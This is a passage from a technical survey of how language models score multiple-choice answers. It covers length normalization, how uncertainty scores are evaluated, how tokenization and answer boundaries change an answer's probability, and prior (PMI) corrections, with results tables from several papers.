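With one slight exception, each correction helped when the correct option was short, and all of them hurt when it was long. This is expected of a rule that lowers the scores of long options whether or not they are right. The net effect on a benchmark therefore depends on how often its correct answers are the long ones.

The formula in the paper divides an option's log-probability by its length. Because log-probabilities are negative, dividing by a larger number brings a long option's score closer to zero and should favor that option even more, yet in the reported results the correction favored short options. The results would make sense if the calculation divided the probability itself, which is positive. An option twice as long would then lose half its score at α = 1 and about 7 percent at α = 0.1, which fits the large and small shifts in the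 table. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so its results are better evidence of the trade-off than of what the printed formula does.

### Length in uncertainty scores

Researchers also use log-probabilities to predict whether a model's response is correct. The simplest uncertainty score for this is the negative log-probability of the response. A long response gets a high score partly because of its length, so a method may flag it as doubtful even if every token was easy to predict.

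*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers test these scores. A standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. To compute it, researchers need to know which responses are correct, and they often decide this with an automatic measure such as overlap with a reference answer.

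If the overlap measure gives long responses low marks because they contain words that the reference lacks, and the uncertainty score is also higher for long responses, the two will tend to agree. The uncertainty score will then look good at finding errors even if it does little more than count tokens. Santilli and colleagues proved that any such shared bias systematically distorts the ranking of uncertainty methods. They also found the effect in tests of eight uncertainty methods and seven correctness measures, with four models and four datasets. Correctness judgments made by another language model were the least affected by length.

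A flawed test can also make a good length correction look useless, because it can reward an uncorrected score for its bias. When a correction seems to change little, the test may be the reason. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports that length normalization changed its uncertainty score's performance only slightly, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. On long responses, though, the normalized version did best of all the methods compared.

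Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that uncertainty scores still depended on response length after being normalized for it. They fit a regression that predicts the uncertainty score from the response's length, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. If the regression predicts 10 for a 20-token response that scores 13, the corrected score is 3. They report consistent improvements over length-normalized scores in translation, summarization and question answering.

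The regression estimates the effect of length from data, so unlike dividing by length, it doesn't assume that uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of tokens. But if long responses to a set of questions really are wrong more often, the regression also removes that information.

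## How does tokenization change the probability of the same text?

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and many sequences can spell out the same text. An answer's score therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the text and on the first and last tokens the evaluator counts. Two evaluators can get different scores for the same question, answer, and model.

### The space before the answer

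In the lettered format, the prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and a space separates the colon from the letter. The evaluator can include that space in the prompt and score the token "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score the token "␣D", where ␣ stands for the space. These are separate entries in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, numbers 35 and 423. Suppose a model gives "␣B" a probability of 0.40 and "␣D" 0.30 when the prompt ends at the colon. With the space in the prompt, it might give "B" 0.20 and "D" 0.25, which reverses the ranking.

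Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that researchers use both conventions. They compared the two on 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters, mainly on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions from 57 fields. They also measured calibration error. For this they grouped each model's answers by confidence (the chosen letter's share of the probability on all the letters) and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Here are five of the models:

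| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, "␣D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, "␣D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |

All 15 models were more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of them were statistically significant. Calibration error fell for 12 models. The gains were small but enough to put Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes this gain to HellaSwag, but its results list it under TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 63.3 to 75.0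 percent.

There are arguments for scoring the answer letter both with and without a leading space. Letters in the list of options usually start a line, with no space before them, so scoring "D" reuses the token from the list. Gu and colleagues consider this kind of match important. But in ordinary text, the tokenizer encodes the letter in "Answer: D" as "␣D", so a model learns to predict that token after the colon.

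The results favor the second argument. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also put a space before each letter in the list, "␣D" became the matching token, yet Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with it fell slightly, from 63.9 to 63.3 percent. Numbered options provide a control because Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps a space separate from a digit, so both conventions score the same token. With these options, accuracy was identical under the two conventions.

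The effect persisted when the prompt included five solved examples and when the questions were in Spanish, German, French, Hindi or Chinese. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference in accuracy shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend scoring the space together with the letter and comparing models only when they are scored this way. Their experiments cover option labels, but the same reasoning should apply to the cloze format, where "␣iron" is the usual token after "Answer:".

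### One text, many token sequences

With the space in the prompt, the model processes "␣" and "D" as two tokens, a sequence that its tokenizer would not produce from the full text. The model still gives this sequence some probability, as it does every other sequence that spells the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" then has four token sequences: cab, ca|b, c|ab and c|a|b. The tokenizer always picks the same one, the default sequence, and the raw score covers only that one. The full probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

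$$P(\text{string} \mid x) = \sum_{t \,\text{ spells the string}} P(t \mid x)$$

If a string's default token sequence has a probability of 0.08 and its other three sequences total 0.02, the string has a probability of 0.10 and the default accounts for 80 percent of that. This share affects the ranking in the same way as the share held by one wording of an answer. The string's total doesn't include paraphrases, which each have their own set of token sequences.

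For longer texts, it is impractical to compute the exact sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count more than 10²⁶⁷ such sequences for their own abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. They also prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw random sequences that spell the text, divide each one's probability under the model by the chance of drawing it, and average the results.

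#### How much the default leaves out

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on English and German news and tested them on news and other kinds of text. They measured perplexity per word, which is lower when a model gives the text more probability. Summing the probabilities of a text's token sequences, instead of using only the default sequence, lowered perplexity by up to 1.9 percent on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9 percent on German web pages. A drop of 1.9 percent means the default sequence understates the probability of each word by about 1.9 percent on average, or about 6 percent for a three-word answer. On the abstracts, only about five sequences per text contributed much to the sum.

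Chirkova and colleagues studied GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and found that the sum usually changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5 percent. This sounds negligible, but a small percentage of a log-likelihood can be a large percentage of a probability. The last column here converts their averages into the extra probability for a text of 20 characters:

| Model | Text | Change in log-likelihood | Extra probability, 20 characters |
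|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News | 0.30% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 0.45% | 7% |
| GPT-2 | Transcribed speeches | 1.99% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | Twitter posts | 1.56% | 53% |
| BLOOM | French | 0.10% | 1% |
| BLOOM | Urdu | 1.00% | 13% |
| BLOOM | Basque | 1.31% | 25% |

A typical answer loses less than these averages suggest, because a few words account for most of the omitted probability. Chirkova and colleagues split Wikipedia text into roughly word-sized chunks. They estimated that the default tokenization held more than 99.9 percent of the probability for 90 percent of the chunks, and less than half for only 0.7 percent, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

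Geh and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, with some exceptions. For "tongueless", Google's Gemma model gave 47 percent of the word's probability to the default tokenization and 52 percent to the more natural tongue|less. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", it gave 0.04 percent to the default Hyp|nop|atu|rist and 99.5 percent to Hyp|no|patu|rist. Scoring only the default tokenization therefore underestimates that word's probability by a factor of about 2,500, or 7.8 in log-probability, which is enough to change a ranking.

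#### Does the sum pick better answers?

Geh and colleagues also used estimates of the sum to answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy improved in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, for example from 30.8 to 33.1 percent for Llama 2 on OpenBookQA. But they chose the number of samples that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, and they expected the estimates to approach the default score as the number of samples grew. The gains appeared before that point, so they came from inaccurate estimates and are not evidence that the exact sum would rank answers better. The largest gain, from 16.6 to 22.3 percent for the small model Mamba, is also hard to interpret because both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

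In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025), Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues ranked answer options by the estimated total probability of their alternative tokenizations, leaving out the default one. They used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. Scoring by the default tokenization was more accurate in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With the largest Gemma 3 model, it got 93.4 percent of the ARC science questions right, compared with 81.1 percent for the better of two estimates of the alternatives. The alternatives clearly still carry information about the answer.

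Pohl and colleagues' method first scores every token sequence that differs from the default by one split token, since these hold much of the remaining probability, and then adds other sequences at random. It counts each sequence once, so the total can't exceed the true sum. Importance sampling gave a lower figure than this minimum for 52 to 83 percent of the texts, depending on the model and dataset. Earlier estimates of the omitted probability may therefore be too low, although Pohl and colleagues agree that the default holds most of the total.

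*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the default scores of all possible strings can add up to less than 1. As one remedy, it proposes dividing by the total probability of all default sequences. That total is the same for every complete answer to a given question, so dividing by it doesn't change their ranking.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models are robust to prompts with unusual token splits, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) adds that this robustness varies by language. A model can do well on such prompts and still give very little probability to an unusual split of an answer. Cao and Rimell measured the average loss (negative log-probability) of words that occur more than once in a news text. It was 4.2 at the first occurrence, 2.6 at a later one with the same tokens, and 16.7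 at a later one with different tokens. An evaluator who lists the options in the prompt and then scores their full text should therefore check that each answer has the same tokens in both places.

### Where the answer ends

The raw score of "Paris" also covers longer continuations that start with it, such as "Paris, France" and possibly "Parisian". Most current tokenizers attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so a word's tokens don't show whether the word is complete.

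A question about what climbers clip their rope into might have "car" and "bolt" as its options. If the tokenizer splits "carabiner" into "␣car" and "abiner", a model that favors "carabiner" will give "␣car" a high probability, perhaps 0.60, and "␣bolt" only 0.05. Raw scoring then selects "car", even though the model would almost never give that answer.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Let *B* be the total probability that the next token starts a new word. The probability of a word is then

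$$P(\text{word} \mid x) = P(\text{tokens of the word} \mid x) \times \frac{B(x, \text{word})}{B(x)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the word ends where its tokens end. The denominator is the chance that the last word of the prompt was complete, and it is the same for all options. In the example, suppose a new word starts with probability 0.005 after "␣car" and 0.95 after "␣bolt". Without the shared denominator, "car" gets 0.003 and "bolt" gets 0.048, which reverses the ranking. For an answer of several words, the terms between words cancel, leaving only those at the start and end of the answer. Oh and Schuler (2024) describe the same problem in a paper on how leading spaces distort word probabilities.

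The correction can't distinguish "iron" from "iron oxide", because "iron" is a complete word in both. The longer answer starts with the shorter one, so its raw score can never be higher. If both are options, the evaluator also has to score an end marker, such as a line break or the model's end-of-text token. For a question about what rust mostly consists of, a model might give "iron" a probability of 0.70 and "iron oxide" 0.63. If a line break has a probability of 0.05 after "iron" and 0.60 after "iron oxide", the answers score 0.035 and 0.378 with the line break included.

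An end marker is also useful when the evaluator wants to know how often the model would give exactly this answer and stop. But it works well only if the prompt makes clear where answers end, for instance with solved examples that each end in a line break. Otherwise the score partly reflects style. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.8 but usually adds a comment, so a line break follows only 10 percent of the time. It answers "Lyon" with probability 0.1, and a line break follows 90 percent of the time. With the marker, "Lyon" scores 0.09 and "Paris" only 0.08, although the model is eight times as likely to answer "Paris".

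### Tokenizers that cut the same text differently

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* explains, this method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a collection of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare names tend to stay in several pieces, as do words in languages with little text in the collection. The number of pieces also differs between models because their developers build tokenizers from different text and with different vocabulary sizes.

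Per-token averages are therefore hard to compare across models, even in the case EleutherAI describes, where two models give every string the same probability. In this invented example, the question asks for the capital of Burkina Faso:

| Answer | Raw score, both models | Tokens, model 1 | Per token, model 1 | Tokens, model 2 | Per token, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouagadougou | −3.0 | 5 | −0.6 | 2 | −1.5 |
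| Bamako | −3.6 | 3 | −1.2 | 3 | −1.2 |

Per-token scoring marks the first model right and the second wrong, even though each city has the same probability under both models. Per-byte scores would be the same for both models. But dividing by bytes only rescales the score of the default token sequence. It doesn't add the probability of other token sequences for the same text or move a badly placed token boundary.

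#### Converting tokens to characters

A more thorough solution is to convert the model's token probabilities into probabilities for characters or bytes, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes. The probability that a text begins with a given string is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that start with that string and stop at the first token to reach or pass its end. In the toy vocabulary, the sequences for "ca" are ca, cab, c|a and c|ab. The token "cab" counts because any text that starts with it also starts with "ca".

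Suppose the four token sequences for "ca" have probabilities of 0.030, 0.060, 0.008 and 0.002, which sum to 0.100. If the four sequences for "cab" sum to 0.072, the probability that "b" follows "ca" is 0.072/0.100, or 72 percent. The same calculation solves the problem of the space after "Answer:", because the sum includes the token "␣D" whether or not the evaluator counts the space as part of the prompt. The evaluator still has to decide where the answer ends, because the sum for "D" also includes words like "Dutch".

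A default score takes one run of the model over the text. The exact probability of the text is a sum over all the token sequences that spell it, which can require a run for each sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Estimating the sum also takes a lot of computation. Pohl and colleagues scored 1,000 sequences for each answer, and Chirkova and colleagues drew 30 samples per text, with up to 128 ways of splitting each chunk. A model that works directly with bytes avoids the sum, but Geh and colleagues note that such models can be slow to generate text because their sequences are longer.

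For most multiple-choice tests, the full conversion is therefore hard to justify. Answer boundaries deserve more attention, because a misplaced space or missing end marker can reorder the options within a single model and is easy to fix. Alternative token sequences can also reorder them, but mainly when an option contains a rare or invented word. Differences between tokenizers mostly affect comparisons between models, although token count can reorder answers within one model if the evaluator divides their scores by it.

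## What does dividing by an answer's prior probability correct?

Rare phrases such as "whirlpool bath" tend to score low after any question. To correct for this on a few benchmarks, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which evaluated GPT-3, divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer: " or "A: ". These strings signal that an answer comes next without indicating the question. If "whirlpool bath" is 500 times as probable after the question as after "Answer: ", it scores 500, however rare the phrase is.

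OpenAI's researchers applied this correction only to ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (reading comprehension questions from English exams in China), because it had improved results on those datasets in trials with separate questions. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, it helped on 5 of the 17 datasets that OpenAI examined.

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues proposed using the correction much more widely and adapting the denominator to each task. They call the result *domain-conditional PMI*, short for pointwise mutual information. In logs, the division becomes a subtraction:

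$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid d)$$

Here *x* is the full prompt with the question, and *d* is a short generic prompt from the same kind of task. The second term estimates the answer's prior log-probability. The score is positive if the answer is more probable after *x* than after *d*.

*Dual-objective Language Models* describes the correction as dividing one log-likelihood by another, but its formula takes the log of a ratio of probabilities, which is the same as subtracting the log-likelihoods. Dividing and subtracting can rank options differently. For example, option A might have a log-probability of −8 after the generic prompt and −4 after the question, while option B has −15 and −10. Subtraction favors B, which gained 5 while A gained 4. Division favors A, whose log-probability shrank in magnitude by half, while B's shrank by a third.

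### Choosing the generic prompt

The standard definition of pointwise mutual information uses P(*y*), the answer's probability with no prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of this quantity from GPT-2 and GPT-3 varied wildly. Training doesn't prepare these models to estimate how often a fragment such as "it was 3 AM" occurs on its own, and many answer options are extremely rare on web pages. Even an accurate estimate would cover every use of the phrase, but the evaluator needs to know how often it occurs as an answer.

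Their generic prompt is usually the end of the real one. For "The bar closed because" it is just "because", so the correction measures how probable "it was 3 AM" is as the cause of something or other. These are some of the generic prompts they used:

| Task | Generic prompt |
|---|---|
| Choose the cause or effect of an event (COPA) | "because" or "so" |
| Choose a story's ending (StoryCloze) | "The story continues:" |
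| School science (ARC, OpenBookQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | "the answer is:" |
| Classify a question by type (TREC) | "The answer to this question will be" |

The method doesn't determine which generic prompt is best, and researchers choose differently. When the real prompt contained only the question, Wiegreffe and colleagues used "?" as the generic prompt, because OpenAI's interface did not accept an empty one. When the real prompt also contained solved examples, they left these out of the generic prompt, since a series of answers without questions would make little sense. But solved examples can change how a model phrases its answers, and here that change can affect only the first term of the subtraction.

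### What cancels and what remains

An option's probability is the probability of its answer class times the wording share, and this is true after the generic prompt as well as after the question. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{P(\text{wording} \mid x)}{P(\text{wording} \mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{answer class} \mid x)}{P(\text{answer class} \mid d)} \times \frac{\text{wording share after } x}{\text{wording share after } d}$$

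If a wording has the same share in both contexts, the last factor is 1 and the wording no longer affects the score. The score is then how many times more probable the question makes the answer.

Return to the invented question about the most populous nation in North America, where the United States has a class probability of 0.60 and Canada 0.05. The options are "U.S. of A.", with a wording share of 5 percent, and "Canada", with 80 percent. This table works out the ratio for two different priors for the United States:

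| Prior of the United States | Option | Prior of the answer | Option after generic prompt | Option after question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | U.S. of A. | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 30 |
| | Canada | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 5 |
| High | U.S. of A. | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 2 |
| | Canada | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 5 |

With the low prior, the correction works. Raw scoring ranks Canada first, but the ratio is 30 for the United States and 5 for Canada. Any other name for the United States would also have a ratio of 30, as long as that name's share is the same in both contexts. Other constant factors cancel in the same way. For example, if the default token sequence holds only a small part of a rare word's probability, the loss cancels as long as it is equally large in both contexts.

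With the high prior, the correction picks the wrong answer, Canada. The model assigns the United States 12 times the probability of Canada after the question, but it assigned it 30 times the probability before. The question therefore raised Canada's probability by a factor of 5 and that of the United States by a factor of only 2. When the wording shares stay the same, PMI picks the less probable of two answers whenever the ratio of their priors is larger than the ratio of their probabilities after the question.

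The assumption about wording shares can also fail. If "U.S. of A." gets 5 percent of its class's probability after the generic prompt but only 0.5 percent after a formally worded question, its ratio with the low prior falls from 30 to 3, and Canada again scores higher. Ambiguous words cause a related problem. If a question asks for a flying mammal, the prior of "a bat" also includes the probability of the wooden bat, which makes the correction too large.

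PMI doesn't reliably handle length either, because every added detail that is more predictable after the question than after the generic prompt raises the score. In the invented question about Earth's core, "iron" had a raw score of −1.6 and "magma from the center of the Earth" had −5.2. After "the answer is:", these might have log-probabilities of −7.0 and −13.0. Subtracting gives 5.4 for "iron" and 7.8 for the long wrong answer, which scores higher because it repeats words that fit the question.

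A ratio of 30 isn't a probability, so, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, it is hard to say how much probability the listed options hold after the correction. Turning the ratios into probabilities would require summing over all possible strings, most of which are so improbable that the model's estimates for them are unreliable.

### Questions that compete for an answer

Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so in theory one can compute it from either direction:

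$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The probability of the question, P(*x*), is the same for every option, so ranking the options by PMI should be the same as ranking them by P(*x* | *y*), the probability of the question given the answer. Some researchers compute this probability directly by putting the answer before the question. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, earlier work with GPT-2 found that this made accuracy less variable and improved the worst results.

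Wiegreffe and colleagues object that this replaces one kind of competition with another. The probabilities of all questions given a certain answer add up to at most 1, so if an answer fits many questions, each question gets a smaller share, which lowers the answer's score. They see no reason why PMI should generally agree with a ranking by the total probability of each answer class.

The high-prior case is an example of this. Suppose the model assigns the question about the most populous nation a probability of 0.001 among all possible questions. If the answer is the United States, the question's probability is 0.002, because so many other questions have the same answer. If the answer is Canada, the question's probability is 0.005. Dividing by the prior therefore gives Canada the higher score, even though the model gives it a lower probability as the answer to this question.

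Whether to divide by the prior depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Ranking answers by PMI is equivalent to replacing the model's prior with one that treats all answers as equally likely, then updating on the question. This may be sensible for predicting the answer key of a test whose writers don't favor common answers, since being common on the web doesn't make a phrase more likely to be correct there. But if the evaluator wants to know which answer the model assigns the highest probability, the prior is part of that probability and shouldn't be removed.

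In medical diagnosis, discarding the prior is riskier, because common diseases are more often the right diagnosis. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), a dataset paper on diagnosis from written accounts, ranks diagnoses by a per-token version of PMI to discount generally frequent labels. It warns that subtracting more than the full prior can penalize common but correct labels. As the United States example shows, subtracting exactly the full prior can do this too.

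### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 test sets from 13 datasets, with four GPT-2 and four GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They also recorded how often the option with the highest prior was correct, as a check on whether the models used the question at all. These are five of the results for the largest model:

| Benchmark | Prior only | Raw | Per token | PMI |
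|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

PMI gave this model higher accuracy than raw scoring on 12 of the 16 test sets, the same accuracy on one and lower accuracy on three. The largest gain by far was almost 25 points, on OpenBookQA.

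The accuracy of the prior alone, shown in the "prior only" column, explains much of where PMI helps. Guessing would get 20 percent right on CommonsenseQA and about 25 percent on the other four. On OpenBookQA, the option with the highest prior was correct less than half as often as a random guess, so the prior was misleading and subtracting it helped. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, that option was correct more often than a guess, so subtracting the prior removed useful information. COPA is one exception to this pattern, since the prior alone got 56.0 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and PMI still raised accuracy from 85.2 to 89.2 percent.

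Holtzman and colleagues explain the failures in similar terms. HellaSwag's wrong endings come from GPT-2, and many fit the topic but are strange even on their own. PMI measures how well an ending fits the description and largely cancels out how strange the ending is. ARC-Easy has many stock answers, such as the statement that ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air. These answers have a high prior and are often correct, so raw scores do well.

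The correction also failed on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Always choosing the more common answer gives 62.2 percent accuracy, and no scoring method beat this with any model of up to 13 billion parameters. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the questions require more reasoning than these models could manage. If so, changing how the answers are scored would not help much.

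PMI also doesn't stop accuracy from varying with the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. PMI had the higher average accuracy at every model size. For the largest model, it averaged 74.8 percent against 72.5 percent, with standard deviations across prompts of 14.0 and 15.7 points, so the choice of prompt affected accuracy much more than the correction did.

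The main gains also appear in other experiments. In the original GPT-3 evaluation, dividing by the prior gave 57.6 percent accuracy on OpenBookQA, close to the 58.0 percent here. Wiegreffe and colleagues later measured an increase from 33.6 to 57.8 percent on OpenBookQA and from 58.2 to 63.6 percent on 500 CommonsenseQA questions with a similar GPT-3 model. They tested six models on three benchmarks with zero to eight solved examples. When the prompts did not list the options, PMI was more accurate than raw scoring in 88 of 90 combinations. When the prompts did list them, PMI usually reduced the accuracy of the strongest instruction-tuned models.

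### Subtracting only part of the prior

If the prior contains some useful information, an evaluator might subtract only part of it. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, tested this idea with a score that can be written as

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \beta \log P(y \mid d)$$

where β = 0 gives the raw score and β = 1 gives PMI. They chose β for each model and benchmark on a separate set of questions with known answers. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

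| Benchmark | Raw | β = 1 | Tuned β | Value of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 28.0% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 1.09 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.1% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 0.68 |
| HellaSwag | 59.2% | 62.7% | 72.4% | 0.76 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.2% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0.44 |
| PIQA | 79.3% | 66.3% | 78.9% | 0.60 |
| Average of 15 benchmarks | 59.6% | 62.4% | 66.7% | 0.73 |

Tuning β raised accuracy more on average than the full correction did, and on ARC-Easy, where the full correction lost 7 points, tuning gained 2. But tuning requires labeled questions, and the best β varied a lot. It averaged 1.39 for the smallest GPT-2 model, so the best correction often subtracted more than the full prior. Tuning can also do slightly worse than the full correction. On ARC-Challenge, the largest model scored 49.2 percent with the tuned β and 50.6 percent with β = 1.

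Tuning β can't fix every error, as the invented example shows. With the low prior for the United States, any β above about 0.14 scores "U.S. of A." above "Canada". With the high prior, "U.S. of A." is less probable than "Canada" after the question but more probable after the generic prompt, so no positive β can rank it first.

The two sets of experiments also gave conflicting results for the full correction. Both papers report results for the largest GPT-3 model on 14 of the same benchmarks. On HellaSwag, PMI reduced accuracy by 4 points in the first paper and increased it by 3 to 4 points in the second. On TREC, it increased accuracy from 47.2 to 58.4 percent in one paper and reduced it from 52.4 to 47.0 percent in the other. Accuracy on COPA also rose in one paper and fell in the other.

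A likely reason is that the prompts differed. Whitammer and colleagues allow the short prompt to include information specific to the question, such as a phrase the answer has to continue. Subtracting the ending's score after such a prompt removes less of the information about whether the ending makes sense on its own.

 

That explanation is uncertain because a prior measured after such a phrase also reflects how well the ending fits the phrase, and subtracting it can remove useful information too. Either way, the two papers tested slightly different corrections.

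### Is competition between wordings the reason?

Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain why the correction works. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to correcting for surface-form competition, and they designed an experiment that removes this competition. They used COPA, which has questions such as "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They flipped the order so that the options came first, as "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and scored the continuation "the bar closed" after each. Because the scored string is the same for both options, their wordings no longer compete.

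GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher raw score in the original version, but in the flipped version "the bar closed" is more probable after "It was 3 AM so". Replacing "3 AM" with "3:30AM" lowers that answer's raw score in the original version but leaves the flipped score at about −12.

The results for the whole dataset are less clear:

| Model size | Raw, original | PMI, original | Raw, flipped |
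|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 61.0% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 350M | 67.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| 760M | 69.8% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| 1.6B | 69.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 2.7B | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 6.7B | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 13B | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| 175B | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

Raw, per-token and PMI scoring give identical results on the flipped version because it scores the same continuation for both options. The continuation's length and prior are therefore the same for both, so neither correction can change the ranking. The three methods would agree whether or not competition had caused errors in the original version.

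A better test is whether raw scoring improves when the questions are flipped. In Holtzman and colleagues' table, accuracy rises at only four of the eight model sizes, stays the same at one and falls at three, including the largest, although they write that flipping improves it. On average, flipping adds 0.7 points, while PMI adds 2.9 points on the original questions. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have 500 questions, so one point is only five questions.

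The experiment therefore only weakly supports the claim that competition is the main cause, and it is also weak evidence against it because flipping changes more than the competition. Holtzman and colleagues point out that "so" and "because" are not perfect inverses and that the original phrasing is probably more natural, which could hide a benefit. A cleaner test would keep the questions unchanged and replace rare wordings of the options with common ones. The gains from PMI should then shrink if competition explains them.

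Another explanation, from Whitammer and colleagues, is that language models give too much weight to recent words and too little to earlier ones. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and later says "My name is". A small dialogue model gives "Alex" a probability of 1.9 percent and "Natasha" 1.7 percent. When the model receives only the most recent part of the conversation, "Natasha" gets just 0.004 percent. Combining the two sets of probabilities, with a negative weight on the short context, raises "Natasha" to 20.5 percent and leaves "Alex" at 2.2 percent. Competition between wordings can't explain the original error, because "Alex" is not another wording of "Natasha".

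They found large gains from the same method on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model improved from 57.3 to 73.5 percent. Whitammer and colleagues argue that surface-form competition is impossible on this task because every token in the vocabulary is a candidate. That is slightly too strong, since "sofa" and "couch" can split an answer's probability even when both are candidates. But synonyms seem unlikely to account for a gain of 16 points.

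On this account, PMI helps by amplifying the effect of the question, so models that make better use of long contexts should need it less. The results on LAMBADA fit this prediction, since the best weight for the short context was −0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 model and −0.2 for the largest GPT-3 model. Both explanations may be partly right, and an improvement in accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

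### Tests on newer models

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared PMI with other answering methods in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*. They tested six Gemma and Qwen models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using "Answer:" as the generic prompt. Their main results report the highest accuracy among eight methods, including raw, per-token and PMI scoring, so PMI's accuracy was no higher than that.

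On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best of the eight averaged 42.8 percent across the models. Scoring option letters, with a correction for each model's preference for certain letters, averaged 46.3 percent. Letter scoring also had the higher average on the other three benchmarks, so PMI can't have beaten it on any of the four. Letter scoring also divides by a prior, but it is the prior of a letter such as "A" and doesn't depend on the answer's text. Zhu and colleagues estimated this prior from a small set of additional questions.

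Tests on models that take images as well as text give little reason to expect a general benefit either. In the photo tests by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, results improved when the correct option was short and worsened when it was long, with an average change of between −2 and +0.5 points across the four sets of questions. In the cloze format, a long option usually has a low prior, so the subtraction tends to help it. But these models favored long options even without the relevant image, so the subtraction worked against long options, whether or not they were correct.

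Evaluators who still use PMI tend to reserve it for particular benchmarks. *Dual-objective Language Models* uses it for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, where it had worked well for GPT-3, and uses per-character scores for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, where PMI had not. Choosing the score by benchmark is a reasonable way to get high accuracy on known tests, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose a score for new questions without an answer key, because the evaluator can't tell whether the prior favors the right answers or the wrong ones.

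## What does calibration against a content-free prompt correct?

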